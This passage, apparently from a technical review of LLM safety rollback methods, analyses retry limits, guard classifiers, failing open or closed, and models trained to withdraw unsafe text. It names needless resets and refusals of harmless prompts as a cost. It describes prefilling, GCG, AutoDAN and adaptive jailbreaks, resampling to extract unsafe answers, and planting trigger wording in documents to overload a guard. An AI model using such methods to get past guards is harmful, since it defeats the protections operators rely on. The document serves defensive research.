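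Self-criticism has the best combination of safety and quality scores. It is safer than contrastive decoding by only 0.04 percentage points, or one answer in 2,500, which is too small a difference to mean anything, but its quality score is six points higher. Weaker contrastive decoding (α = 0.5) kept a quality score of 57.70, but 9.17% of its responses were still harmful.

The result for reward-guided decoding is harder to interpret because it ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the other methods used 0.7 by default. More varied sampling could have helped by itself. In a separate test of self-criticism, a temperature of 1.1 gave the fewest harmful responses.

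Hu and colleagues also took the self-criticism method apart:

| What the retry added | Harmful response rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| The opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| The request for self-criticism only | 5.79% | 54.72 |
| Both | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The fixed phrase alone, with no request to reflect, produced about 70% of the total improvement. Replacing it with "...wait" in the full method worked about as well, with 4.44% harmful responses. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the answer with words that usually precede a change of course. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, since an apology resembles the opening of a refusal.

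Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, go further by letting the designer write the correction. Their program follows rules taken from a medical protocol. When the model's reasoning breaks a rule, the program edits the text or forces the required words, and the model continues from there. On invented cases of sudden hearing loss, the share of answers that followed the protocol rose from 25.1% to 83.5% for the target condition. The method works when an expert can say in advance what the text should contain. Designers of a general chat service cannot write such rules for every harmful request, although a stock apology is a crude version of one.

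### Why plain resampling gained so little

Measuring the effect of plain resampling requires the harmful response rate without any intervention. The text of the main experiment does not include this rate, but the pilot study's figure of 12.28% is probably the right baseline. Both experiments use the same generator and default sampling settings. The pilot's dataset is unnamed, but its result for contrastive decoding on every token, 6.55%, also appears in the BeaverTails results for the same method.

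On that assumption, plain resampling lowered the rate of harmful responses by 2.2 percentage points, eliminating 18% of them, while self-criticism eliminated 63%. If every harmful response had the same chance of being replaced with a safe one on each of five attempts, an 18% success rate would imply a chance of about 4% per attempt. More likely, a few prompts had a fair chance of a safe continuation and most had almost none.

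The main reason is probably that the prefix often still holds a compliant opening. The sampling settings make this worse. The program considered only the 20 most probable tokens, and of these kept only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. If the vocabulary in the textbook example "So long and thanks for" had only four words, a temperature of 0.7 would give "all" a probability of 0.51, "the" 0.34, "your" 0.11 and "that" 0.04. The first two together exceed 80%, so the program would drop "your" and "that", and retrying could never produce them. The program drops the first word of a refusal in the same way when more probable words that continue the harmful answer already add up to 80%.

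### One classifier triggered the rollback and measured the result

The experiment's main weakness, which appears in its appendix, is that it used the same classifier, HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, to guide generation and to grade the results. The harmful response rate is the share of final answers the classifier flagged. During generation, the loop used the classifier to decide when to roll back, and kept resampling until the output passed. In reward-guided decoding, the classifier also supplied the bonus.

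A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose that for a set of difficult prompts, 80% of draws are harmful and caught by the classifier, 10% are harmful but missed, and 10% are safe. Without retries, the measured rate of harmful answers is 80% and the true rate is 90%. With five retries, all six draws fail in 26% of cases, and the system delivers a flagged answer. In the other 74%, a draw passes, but half of the draws that pass are harmful. The true rate is therefore 63%, while the measured rate is 26%. The measured rate has fallen by 54 percentage points, twice the true drop of 27.

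This bias especially affects the claim that rollback made contrastive decoding safer. Contrastive decoding left 6.55% of answers harmful when applied to every token and 4.57% when used inside the rollback loop. The classifier that counted the harmful answers had already screened the rollback answers, but not the others.

The comparison between the retry methods is more trustworthy, because they all had this advantage and plain resampling still gained little. But some may have benefited more than others. Reward-guided decoding steers directly towards a high score from the classifier. Self-criticism adds remarks about harm and misuse, which might lead a classifier to rate the answer as responsible even if some harmful content remains. Human ratings would have settled the question.

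The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* offers a partial check. The Qwen team ran CARE with their streaming guard on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They kept the 40-token buffer and the limit of five retries, and used two other models as judges. The share of safe answers rose as follows:

| Mode and judge | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% |
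| No reasoning, WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| Reasoning, WildGuard | 59.0% | 88.9% |

Given gains of this size under separate judges, the original improvement is unlikely to have been only a measurement artefact. The actual rate of unsafe answers remains uncertain, since with reasoning one judge rated 28% of the answers unsafe and the other 11%. The replication was also not independent, because several of the same people worked on both projects and a closely related version of the larger judge was used in labelling the guard's training data. The team also did not test plain resampling, so the results do not show how much the self-criticism contributed.

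In the same report, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that combined the guard's verdicts with a helpfulness score. With reasoning but without rollback, 83.4% of the trained model's answers were safe according to Qwen3-235B, and 97.4% according to WildGuard. Both figures are well above those for CARE, but the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably helped.

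Kang and colleagues' results do not resolve the problem of circular measurement. Their method had the lowest risk of those they compared, but they define risk as the probability of harm estimated by a guard model. Their statistical guarantee can limit only this estimate, not how unsafe the output actually is.

### Going further back after repeated failure

If several attempts from one point fail, the choice of that point is a likely cause. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, applied this idea in a system that writes computer programs. The system generates one line at a time, checks the result for syntax errors and repetition, and runs a few tests. After a failure, it first returns to the reported location of the error. On the third failure in a row at the same location, it instead returns to the statement where the model was least certain, which may be further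 back. One of the measures of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

The system also makes the failed continuation less likely by multiplying the weight of its first token by 0.9 after each failure. The penalty is mild. If the failed token has a weight of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.30, the runner-up overtakes it after seven failures.

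Wu and colleagues compared return points using CodeLlama-7B, a code-writing model, and gave every strategy the same budget of 1,536 tokens per task. They tested on HumanEval, which has 164 short Python tasks, and on a set of 90 harder competition problems.

| Strategy after a failure | HumanEval tasks solved | Competition problems solved | Average rollbacks per HumanEval task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from the prompt | 38 | 2 | none |
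| Always return to the reported error | 53 | 2 | 72 |
| Return to the error, then to the least certain statement | 68 | 4 | 13 |

The 72 rollbacks per task suggest that the second strategy often got stuck and kept rewriting the same few lines. The strategy with a rule for leaving such places solved 15 more tasks and used fewer tokens. Both strategies used the penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference. In a separate test on HumanEval, removing the penalty lowered the share of solved tasks only from 39% to 37%, or about three tasks. Each result comes from a single run, so a drop that small could easily be chance.

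The method transfers only partly to safety. A failed program usually comes with a line number, and a streaming guard that labels every token can similarly give the position of the first unsafe token. But uncertainty may be a poor guide to where a harmful answer went wrong. In Wu and colleagues' data, average uncertainty was highest for syntax errors, at 1.85, and much lower for mistakes such as passing an invalid value to a function, at 0.70. Harmful text is usually fluent, and the model may have generated it with very low uncertainty. The most useful place to return to would be the point where the model could still have refused. Uncertainty may be high there, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

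*ReTreVal* (2026), a system for mathematical problems, goes back much further. It starts with several different approaches to a problem, and when an answer fails its check, it moves to the best approach it has not yet tried. It also adds a note to the context naming the type of error, such as a missing step or an arithmetic mistake. With a single retry, it recovered 40.9% of failures on the MATH-500 benchmark. The note serves much the same purpose as CARE's self-criticism, but the model does not have to continue from the opening that led to the failure. A chat service could use this method only if it hid the entire answer until the guard accepted it.

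## Why retries are limited, and what happens at the limit

A loop that retries until the guard accepts something may never finish, because some passages have no acceptable replacement. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason for the limit in CARE. A limit also caps the number of unsafe texts the guard could pass by mistake, since every retry is another chance for an error.

### The arithmetic for independent attempts

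The simplest model treats every attempt at a passage as an independent draw with the same odds. Let u be the chance that an attempt is unsafe, m the chance that the guard passes an unsafe text, and f the chance that it rejects a safe one. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- The guard accepts an unsafe text, with probability a = um.
- The guard accepts a safe text, with probability s = (1 − u)(1 − f).
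- The guard rejects the text, with probability r = 1 − a − s.

The system reaches attempt k only if all the earlier ones failed, which has probability r^(k−1). Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of attempts when the system may make at most N:

1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1) = (1 − r^N)/(1 − r)

Every attempt that takes place has the same chance a of putting an unsafe text in front of the user. The chance of delivering an accepted unsafe text is therefore:

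a(1 − r^N)/(1 − r)

Replacing a with s gives the chance of a safe answer, and r^N is the chance that every attempt fails. N includes the first attempt, so N = 5 means a retry limit of four.

In an invented example, a prompt leads to an unsafe text nine times out of ten (u = 0.9), and the guard misses 5% of unsafe texts and rejects 2% of safe ones, so a = 0.045, s = 0.098 and r = 0.857. A system that fails closed refuses when the guard has rejected every attempt. The last column shows a system that fails open by delivering the last rejected text, which is unsafe in 99.8% of cases.

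| Maximum attempts | Safe text accepted | All attempts fail | Unsafe text delivered, failing closed | Unsafe text delivered, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 85.7% | 4.5% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 62.9% | 11.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 36.9% | 46.2% | 16.9% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 21.4% | 24.7% | 46.1% |
| No limit | 68.5% | 0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

More attempts lead to more unsafe text in a system that fails closed by refusing at the limit, even though the guard's accuracy does not change. In a system that fails open, they lead to less, because each attempt is another chance to avoid delivering text the guard has already rejected. An experiment showing that retries improve safety in a system that fails open therefore does not show that they would in one that fails closed.

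Of the texts that the guard accepts, a/(a + s), or 31.5%, are unsafe, whatever the retry limit. Retrying makes the system answer this prompt more often, so it also returns unsafe text more often, even though each accepted answer is no less reliable.

Even with a limit on attempts per request, a user can send the same request again. Someone looking for an unsafe answer to this prompt has about an even chance of getting one within 15 requests if each allows one attempt, or within four if each allows five. To stop this kind of search, a service also has to count refusals per user.

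Most prompts are much easier. With the same guard and a u of 0.05, r is only 0.0665, and a system that allows five attempts makes 1.07 on average. With a single attempt, it would refuse about 6.7% of these requests, and more than a quarter of the refusals would be false alarms. Allowing one retry cuts refusals to 0.4% and raises unsafe answers only from 0.25% to 0.27%.

### What a failure reveals about the prompt

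In this model, the ratio of safe to unsafe answers is the same on every attempt at a given prompt. It is 2.2 to 1 for the difficult prompt and 372 to 1 for the ordinary one. So if the first retry is worthwhile, the fiftieth is too, apart from the compute used. The reason to stop early is that the system does not know which kind of prompt it has, and each failure makes a difficult one more likely.

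Suppose that 95% of requests are like the ordinary prompt and 5% are like the difficult one. The table follows 10,000 requests.

| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Share of these that are difficult | Safe answers accepted | Unsafe answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 8,894 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,060 | 40% | 630 | 21 |
| 3 | 409 | 90% | 75 | 17 |
| 4 | 318 | 99% | 33 | 14 |
| 5 | 270 | 99.9% | 27 | 12 |

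The first retry mostly helps ordinary requests whose first answer was unsafe by chance or wrongly flagged as unsafe. By the third retry, nearly all the remaining requests are difficult, and the system accepts one unsafe answer for every 2.4 safe ones. With these numbers, one or two retries provide most of the benefit. A different mix of prompts or a different guard would change the best limit, but each additional retry would still help less than the one before.

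Many systems set the limit per segment and reset the count after each success, so the risk adds up over a long answer. If each of ten segments has a 1% chance of containing unsafe text, the whole answer has about a 9.6% chance. Adding a limit on total failures per answer would stop a system that keeps producing rejected segments.

### Why real attempts depend on one another

Attempts at the same passage share a prompt, a prefix and a guard, so one failure often makes the next more likely. In the extreme case, where the prefix has no safe continuation (u = 1), an unlimited loop ends only when the guard passes unsafe text by mistake. With m = 0.05, this takes 20 attempts on average. Conductor's *LLM with Guardrails*, an example published with a program for running multi-step workflows, allows only one repair because, it warns, an unlimited repair loop eventually produces text that merely evades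 the judge.

The guard's mistakes may be related too. A miss rate of 5% could mean that the guard misses unsafe texts at random, as the formulas assume, or that it misses every unsafe text on one prompt in twenty and none on the others. In the second case, a system that fails closed would deliver unsafe text on about 4.5% of difficult prompts with any number of retries, because on each prompt the guard would miss either the first unsafe text or none. Real guards probably fall between the two, so the formulas may overstate how fast the risk grows, but they could also understate it if the retry method steers the text towards wording that the guard tends to miss.

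Repeated false alarms can make retries useless. *Output Rails*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, includes a filter that blocks any answer containing the word "proprietary". When the user in the demonstration asks for a sentence with that word, the model writes a harmless one about keeping company information confidential, and the filter blocks it. The system does not retry, but retrying would not help, because no sentence can satisfy both the request and the filter.

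*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough check on whether attempts are independent. The study had a small language model reason about math problems in Swahili and Telugu, where it often got stuck repeating itself. The Loop-Retry method checks for repetition a quarter of the way through the token budget and starts again from the prompt if it finds any, with at most five attempts. Of the medium-difficulty problems, 50.4% needed at least one retry. The average number of attempts was 1.90, compared with the 1.95 expected if attempts were independent.

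Their other method, Formula-Retry, writes a short plan first and keeps it through every retry. With this method, 46.8% of problems needed a retry. If attempts were independent, that rate would give an average of 1.84 attempts per problem, but the actual average was 2.00. The gap is small and the methods differ in other ways, but it is consistent with a flawed plan making the same failure likely to recur.

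### More retries or a larger buffer

Hu and colleagues' buffer test also shows that extra retries can achieve little. With self-criticism, allowing up to 28 retries still left about 4.5% of responses harmful, whereas a single retry with a larger buffer reduced the share to about 1%. They compared the two series by wait tokens, the average number of tokens a user waits for, counting the initial buffer and every regenerated one. The single-retry series reached 1% at about 120 wait tokens, and its share of harmful responses was still falling.

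The harmful share levels off as retries increase, which would not happen if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Even if each attempt failed 90% of the time, 28 in a row would fail only about 5% of the time. The remaining harmful answers must come mostly from passages where a retry had almost no chance of success.

When retries keep failing, a likely cause is harmful text that has already left the buffer and can no longer be rolled back. The guard rereads this text at every check, so it may keep rejecting the answer however harmless the replacement is. With a larger buffer, the method can roll back more of the harmful passage.

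The paper is inconsistent about the buffer size in the retry series. According to the text, both series started from a 40-token buffer with one retry, but according to the figure caption, the retry series used 20 tokens. The caption fits the listed settings better, because the buffer series starts at 20 tokens. But the level of 4.5% is close to the 4.53% that self-criticism reached with 40 tokens in the main experiment. If the caption is right, the retry series used the smallest buffer tested, which may exaggerate the disadvantage of retrying.

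The best result in the buffer series also involved more intervention than "one retry" suggests. It appears to come from the 60-token buffer. If so, the 120-token wait would consist of the initial 60 tokens and an average of one regenerated buffer per answer. The main experiment used a 40-token buffer and had an average wait of 57 tokens, or about 0.43 regenerated buffers per answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from adding self-criticism to more answers, or adding it more often.

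Hu and colleagues also tested a version of CARE that rolls back only once. After the first detection, it applies the chosen change to the rest of the answer and makes no further checks. With plain resampling, 10.72% of responses were harmful, compared with 10.06% for the full loop with up to five retries, so the additional checks and retries lowered the rate by only 0.66 percentage points.

With contrastive decoding at full strength, a single rollback gave fewer harmful responses than the full loop, 3.54% against 4.57%, although the quality score fell from 49.6 to 45.4. This result is more convincing than most in the paper because the shared classifier should have favoured the full loop. But at a strength of 0.75, the full loop gave fewer harmful responses, 7.32% against 9.57%. A strong change that stays in effect can evidently replace many retries, but a weaker one may still need them.

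### Failing open and failing closed

CARE fails open, meaning that it returns an answer at the retry limit even if the classifier still flags it. Hu and colleagues suggest a firm refusal as a possible improvement. In their comparison of retry methods, this would have turned most of the still-flagged answers into refusals, perhaps 4% to 5% of responses with self-criticism and about 10% with plain resampling. The measured rate of harm would have been close to zero for both, so the better method would have been the one that refused less often.

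Failing open makes sense when a rejected text can do little damage. If the fifth attempt is still repeating itself, Loop-Retry accepts it anyway and marks it as an "unhealthy forced accept". The worst outcome is a wrong answer to a maths problem, and researchers can use the mark to count these forced accepts.

Whether a safety system should deliver a rejected text depends on how likely that text is to be unsafe, which is u(1 − m)/r in the model above. For the ordinary prompt, this probability is 71%, even though only 5% of drafts are unsafe. In a mix of prompts, it rises with each failure, because difficult prompts make up more of the remaining requests. The argument for delivering a rejected text is therefore weakest at the limit. Welbl and colleagues' system returns the least toxic sample, which is a milder form of delivering rejected text, but that sample has still failed the check.

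Failing closed has its own risks when the user has already seen part of the answer. Suppose the system is giving first-aid instructions and the guard keeps rejecting the third step. If the answer stops there, the user may act on the first two steps without knowing that something is missing. The closing message should at least make clear that the answer is incomplete.

A prepared message is safer than one the model writes on the spot, because the operator can check it in advance. The message should also bypass the guard, because the bias that Liu and colleagues found with blank responses could lead the guard to reject a short refusal. NeMo Guardrails uses a fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", which operators can replace, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*. In the tutorial, the filter for "proprietary" has its own reply, which says the chatbot cannot talk about proprietary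 technology. A specific message helps an honest user rephrase the question, but it also shows an attacker which rule to avoid.

A system can also ask the user for more information, an option AWS describes for the Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. For some results, including those where the meaning is ambiguous, the application asks the user to clarify and then checks the clarified input. For other failures, it rewrites the answer using feedback from the check. Unlike plain resampling, clarification gives the next attempt new information. It works better for honest users with unclear questions than for people trying to get around the guard, who can give a false explanation.

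### Limits in published systems

Published limits are mostly low. Guardrails AI's *Guards* documents a Python library that checks model output against rules the developer chooses and asks the model again if the output fails. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a guard for agents that operate a computer, where each retry is a new proposal for the next action. The table compares these two systems with the others. The entries for Conductor and NVIDIA describe their published examples, which developers can change.

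| System | What it checks | Maximum retries | What happens when they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Harmful text | 5 in the main experiment | Generation continues |
| Guardrails AI | Rules chosen by the developer | 1 by default | The application receives a failure flag and decides |
| Conductor | Compliance with a written policy | 1 repair | The workflow ends with a named error |
| NVIDIA | Compliance with a written policy | None | A fixed refusal |
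| OSGuard | Unsafe or irrelevant actions | 2 | The task ends as a failure |
| Loop-Retry | Repetition | 4 | The last attempt goes through with a mark |

When the retries run out, Guardrails AI returns an output that may be invalid, with a field showing whether it passed, and leaves the application to decide what to do. An application that displays the output without reading the field fails open, perhaps without its developer realising it. The library can also return nothing or raise an error, as Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* explains. The company announced that in version 0.6 the default response to a failed check would change from doing nothing to raising an error, which makes it harder to fail open by accident. The library can't ask the model again when streaming, so a developer who wants both has to build a separate buffer and rollback loop.

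The library has a separate rule for technical faults such as timeouts and lost connections. It repeats these calls after increasing delays, until the delay reaches 60 seconds. Counting these retries separately makes sense because a lost connection isn't evidence about whether the next text will be safe. Repeating a call that returned no text also doesn't give the guard an extra chance to miss unsafe text.

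Conductor's example fails closed, but it can still expose a rejected draft after a successful repair. A judge model compares the draft with the policy and writes an instruction for the repair. Another model rewrites the draft, and the judge checks the new version. If the repair passes, the workflow returns the original draft in a field called "answer" and the repaired text in a separate field, so an application that displays only "answer" will show the user the draft that the judge rejected.

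The judge in this example sees the draft and the policy but not the user's request, so that instructions hidden in the request cannot influence it. The judge therefore lacks context it may need, since the same sentence can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another. Conductor's documentation also says that a model checking a model is not a security control, and recommends fixed pattern checks for hard rules.

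The test of OSGuard shows that a retry limit can stop both safe and unsafe tasks. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two tasks ended because every proposal for an action had failed. Without the guard, one of those two had been completed safely and the other unsafely. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they don't show how much harm stopping would do in real use, where an agent might leave a file half edited.

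### When a different method replaces another retry

A system that has failed several times can change its method before it stops retrying. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared three ways to improve 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 in an automatic evaluation of eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. The system could try each method up to three times. A separate model rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original answers averaged 4.70.

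| Method | Answers that reached the threshold | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and try again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Give the feedback to the original model | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Give the feedback to a separate safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Switching to another model fixed almost all the failures, but the answers became much less useful. The 96.9% figure also calls for caution because the same evaluation guided the rewriting and judged whether it had worked, and the separate model was instructed to satisfy all eight qualities. Verma and colleagues also work for the company that develops the system.

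The results are more informative about retrying in general than about harmful text. Of the 4,276 answers from which the 426 came, only 0.9% failed on safety, while about 93% failed on transparency. Success without feedback also varied widely by subject: retrying succeeded for 21 of 22 customer-support answers but only a third of the answers about computer code. A single retry limit would therefore allow too many retries for some subjects and too few for others.

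When the original model received feedback, 169 answers still failed, and 21 of these were worse than at the start. A system that fails open should therefore not assume that the last attempt is the best. It can keep the scores of all attempts and return the attempt with the highest score, but this depends on the scores being accurate.

### Using false alarms to overload a service

Retries also let someone attack a service without producing any harmful text. An attacker who knows what wording triggers the guard might place it in a web page or a shared document. When a user asks for a summary, an accurate and harmless answer repeats that wording, and the guard rejects it. Each such request uses all its attempts and then ends in a refusal.

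With the ordinary prompts above, a system makes 1.07 attempts per request on average. If 10% of requests fell into such a trap and used all five permitted attempts, total attempts would rise by about 37%. A lower limit reduces the extra work, but the affected users still get no answer.

Failing open would give those users an answer but create a worse weakness, because anyone who could make the guard reject every attempt would get the final text through anyway. When rejections suddenly increase, it is safer to allow fewer retries and send the prepared reply sooner, while keeping every check.

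Operators can detect the problem by regularly sending the system requests they know are harmless and recording how many it refuses. Conductor recommends logging the texts that pass as well as those that fail, because a log of failures alone cannot show that a check has stopped rejecting anything.

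## Models trained to withdraw their own text

CARE needs a guard model running next to the generator. The alternative is to train the generator to do the guard's work. When the generator produces a special token added to its vocabulary, which users never see, the serving software discards some of the text before it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced this approach for safety. It was released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its reset token discards the whole answer so far, and the model then writes a new one, which is all the user sees. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure,", resets, and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

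### Teaching a model to start again

Training has two stages. Ordinary safety data pairs a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺. It often includes an unsafe answer y⁻ as well, which normal fine-tuning leaves out. Zhang and colleagues use the beginning of y⁻. They cut it at random points until Llama Guard 2 classifies the piece as unsafe. The piece must be long enough to show the harm, but a late cut would teach the model to waste tokens before resetting. If h is this harmful opening, fine-tuning minimises the average of

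L = −log p(reset, y⁺ | x, h) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset after h and then give the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer.

The opening h appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but is not trained to produce it. In the paper's illustration, the user asks where to hide cocaine at work, and h is "Maybe try hiding". If the loss included these words, the model would learn to start with bad advice and then take it back.

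The second stage is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, compared with the model as it was before this stage. Zhang and colleagues build two kinds of pair:

| Purpose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a needed reset | h, reset, y⁺ | y⁻, which also begins with h |
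| Penalise a needless reset | y⁺ | the start of y⁺, reset, y⁻ |

In the pair that rewards a reset, both answers begin with h. DPO uses the difference between their log probabilities, so the contribution of h cancels out, and training again doesn't reward the model for writing it.

The training pair that penalises a reset is less well designed. Its rejected answer has two faults, the needless reset and the unsafe text that follows, so the model can avoid the penalty by avoiding only the unsafe text. No training pair penalises replacing one safe answer with another. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would do this, with safe text after the needless reset, but left it out for simplicity.

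After a reset, the discarded text stays in the model's context, whereas CARE deletes it from the cache. Keeping the text matches the training examples, in which y⁺ follows h and the reset token, and Zhang and colleagues expect the failed attempt to help the model write a safer one. A compliant opening left in the prefix weakens external rollback, but here training gives the model a strong signal to change course at the reset token. The method assumes at most one reset per answer, which keeps it compatible with standard training algorithms.

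### Fewer violations, many resets

Zhang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, starting from versions without earlier safety training. They compared each model with a baseline trained on the same data without resets. About 90% of the data was for general helpfulness. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections, using greedy decoding, and judged the answers with Llama Guard 2.

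| Model and training | Violations, baseline | Violations, with resets | Answers containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, fine-tuning and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuning and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning alone hardly helped because the models almost never used the token. After DPO, Llama's violations fell from about 54 prompts to 15. Gemma's improvement was smaller and less consistent. On one of the four collections, which had 100 prompts, its violations rose from five to eight.

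The abstract gives Llama's baseline as 6.1% and describes the trained model as four times as safe. The published version repeats the 6.1%, but its results table still gives a baseline of 5.2% to 5.3%, which agrees with the results for the four separate collections. The 6.1% is probably a mistake, since it is also Gemma's result with resets. By the table's figures, violations fell by a factor of about three and a half.

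Llama Guard 2 had also filtered the training data and chosen the harmful openings. The models may therefore have learned its criteria for harm, including its mistakes. The problem is milder than in the CARE experiments because the classifier did not screen the answers during the test.

Llama's baseline gave an unsafe answer to about one prompt in twenty, but the trained model reset on half of all prompts. Unless the training made harmful openings far more common, most of these resets were unnecessary. Making the reset token much less likely only doubled the rate of unsafe answers, to about 3%. In one published example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. The model also failed to reset in some cases where it should have, such as when it was asked to threaten an actor on behalf of a film director and wrote the message.

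On general prompts the models almost never reset, so a needless reset usually delays the response to a request that already sounds harmful. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a model grades out of 10, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. But Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a needless reset could replace a good answer with a refusal.

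Resets helped more when the models sampled their answers. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 raised the Llama baseline's violation rate from 5.2% to 14.4%, but raised the reset-trained model's only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Random sampling sometimes starts a harmful answer that greedy decoding would have avoided, and a model that can reset can discard that start and begin again. A malicious user can still improve the odds of getting an unsafe answer by trying repeatedly. With ten samples per prompt, the reset-trained Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% for the baseline.

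### What happens under attack

The training examples resemble one common attack closely. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. Other attacks change the prompt instead. GCG uses an automated search to find a string, usually gibberish, that makes a harmful answer more likely, and AutoDAN produces long prompts in the style of human jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which searches for wording that draws out a harmful answer and keeps the reset token improbable throughout. The results for Llama after DPO were as follows:

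| Attack | Success against baseline | Success against reset-trained model | Answers containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The adaptive attack suppressed many resets but succeeded only slightly more often than GCG, and against Gemma it succeeded less often (27.5% versus 32.0%). The attacker has to keep the reset token improbable at every step of the answer, which becomes harder as the answer gets longer. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one search method with up to an hour of computing per prompt, and a better method might succeed more often.

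Under AutoDAN, the most successful attack, Llama also failed in a different way, by giving unsafe answers even after a reset. Only 15.5% of its answers contained no reset, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded, so at least 21.5% of the answers must have been unsafe despite a reset. That is at least a quarter of the answers with a reset, which conflicts with the paper's observation that text after a reset is almost always safe. The second attempt has the same prompt in its context as the first, so an attack can affect both.

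Zhang and colleagues mention a simple remedy in a footnote, which is for the service to return a prepared refusal whenever the model resets. This would have limited the success rate of AutoDAN attacks on Llama to 15.5%. But it would also have turned every false alarm into a refusal. Llama reset on half of the ordinary harmful prompts, and all of these would have received the same refusal, even where the model could have written something more useful.

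### Withdrawing part of an answer

A reset needlessly discards safe text if only the last sentence is unsafe. BSAFE (2025), an earlier method by Sel and some of the team behind *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, instead returns to a point inside the answer. The model emits a token that names the type of violation, repeats the harmful passage, writes a safe replacement and continues the answer. It learns this from fine-tuning on artificial conversations in which another model has planted harmful sentences and corrected them. In the original tests, which used Gemma 2 9B and placed harmful text in the middle of an answer, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against a model trained to reset and 9% against BSAFE.

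The artificial conversations were poor examples of good writing. Sel and colleagues compared a model trained on them with a standard instruction-tuned model on general chat questions, and a stronger model judging the answers preferred the BSAFE-trained model's only 28.2% of the time. This loss of quality did not show up on the maths benchmarks in the original study.

Their newer method replaces the repetition with a number. The model emits a token for the category, such as toxicity or health, and then a token meaning "go back X tokens". As with resets, the withdrawn text stays in the model's context, and only the software that handles the output removes it. The method still needs a buffer at least as long as the passage it withdraws. An operator can make withdrawal more or less likely for each category without retraining the model.

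Each training example starts with a good answer written by the model itself. Another model inserts a harmful passage partway through, so the correct return point and a safe continuation are known in advance. The published formula for these examples omits the inserted passage from the model's input. This must be a mistake, because training on the formula as written would teach the model to withdraw text it had not yet written. Models trained on this data were preferred over models with standard instruction tuning 49.4% of the time, which is practically a tie.

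### Learning from the model's own errors

After fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples, Sel and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it writes complete answers and receives a reward for each. A language model acting as critic marks any violations, and the reward depends on what the model did about them:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and withdraws nothing | +1 |
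| Withdraws a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Withdraws a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Withdraws harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation without withdrawing anything | −1 |

This scheme penalizes every needless withdrawal, which the DPO pairs do not. It also implies a threshold for when to withdraw. Suppose the latest passage is a violation with probability q, the rest of the answer is safe, and repairs always succeed. The average reward is then q − 0.5(1 − q) for withdrawing the passage and (1 − q) − q for leaving it, so withdrawing is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If repairs sometimes fail, the threshold is slightly higher.

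The two main benchmarks use LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. One consists of harmful queries, and the other inserts harmful text in the middle of an answer. The table gives the range of attack success across five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful queries | Harmful text planted mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
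| Reinforcement learning without withdrawal | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Fine-tuning on withdrawal examples | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| The same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

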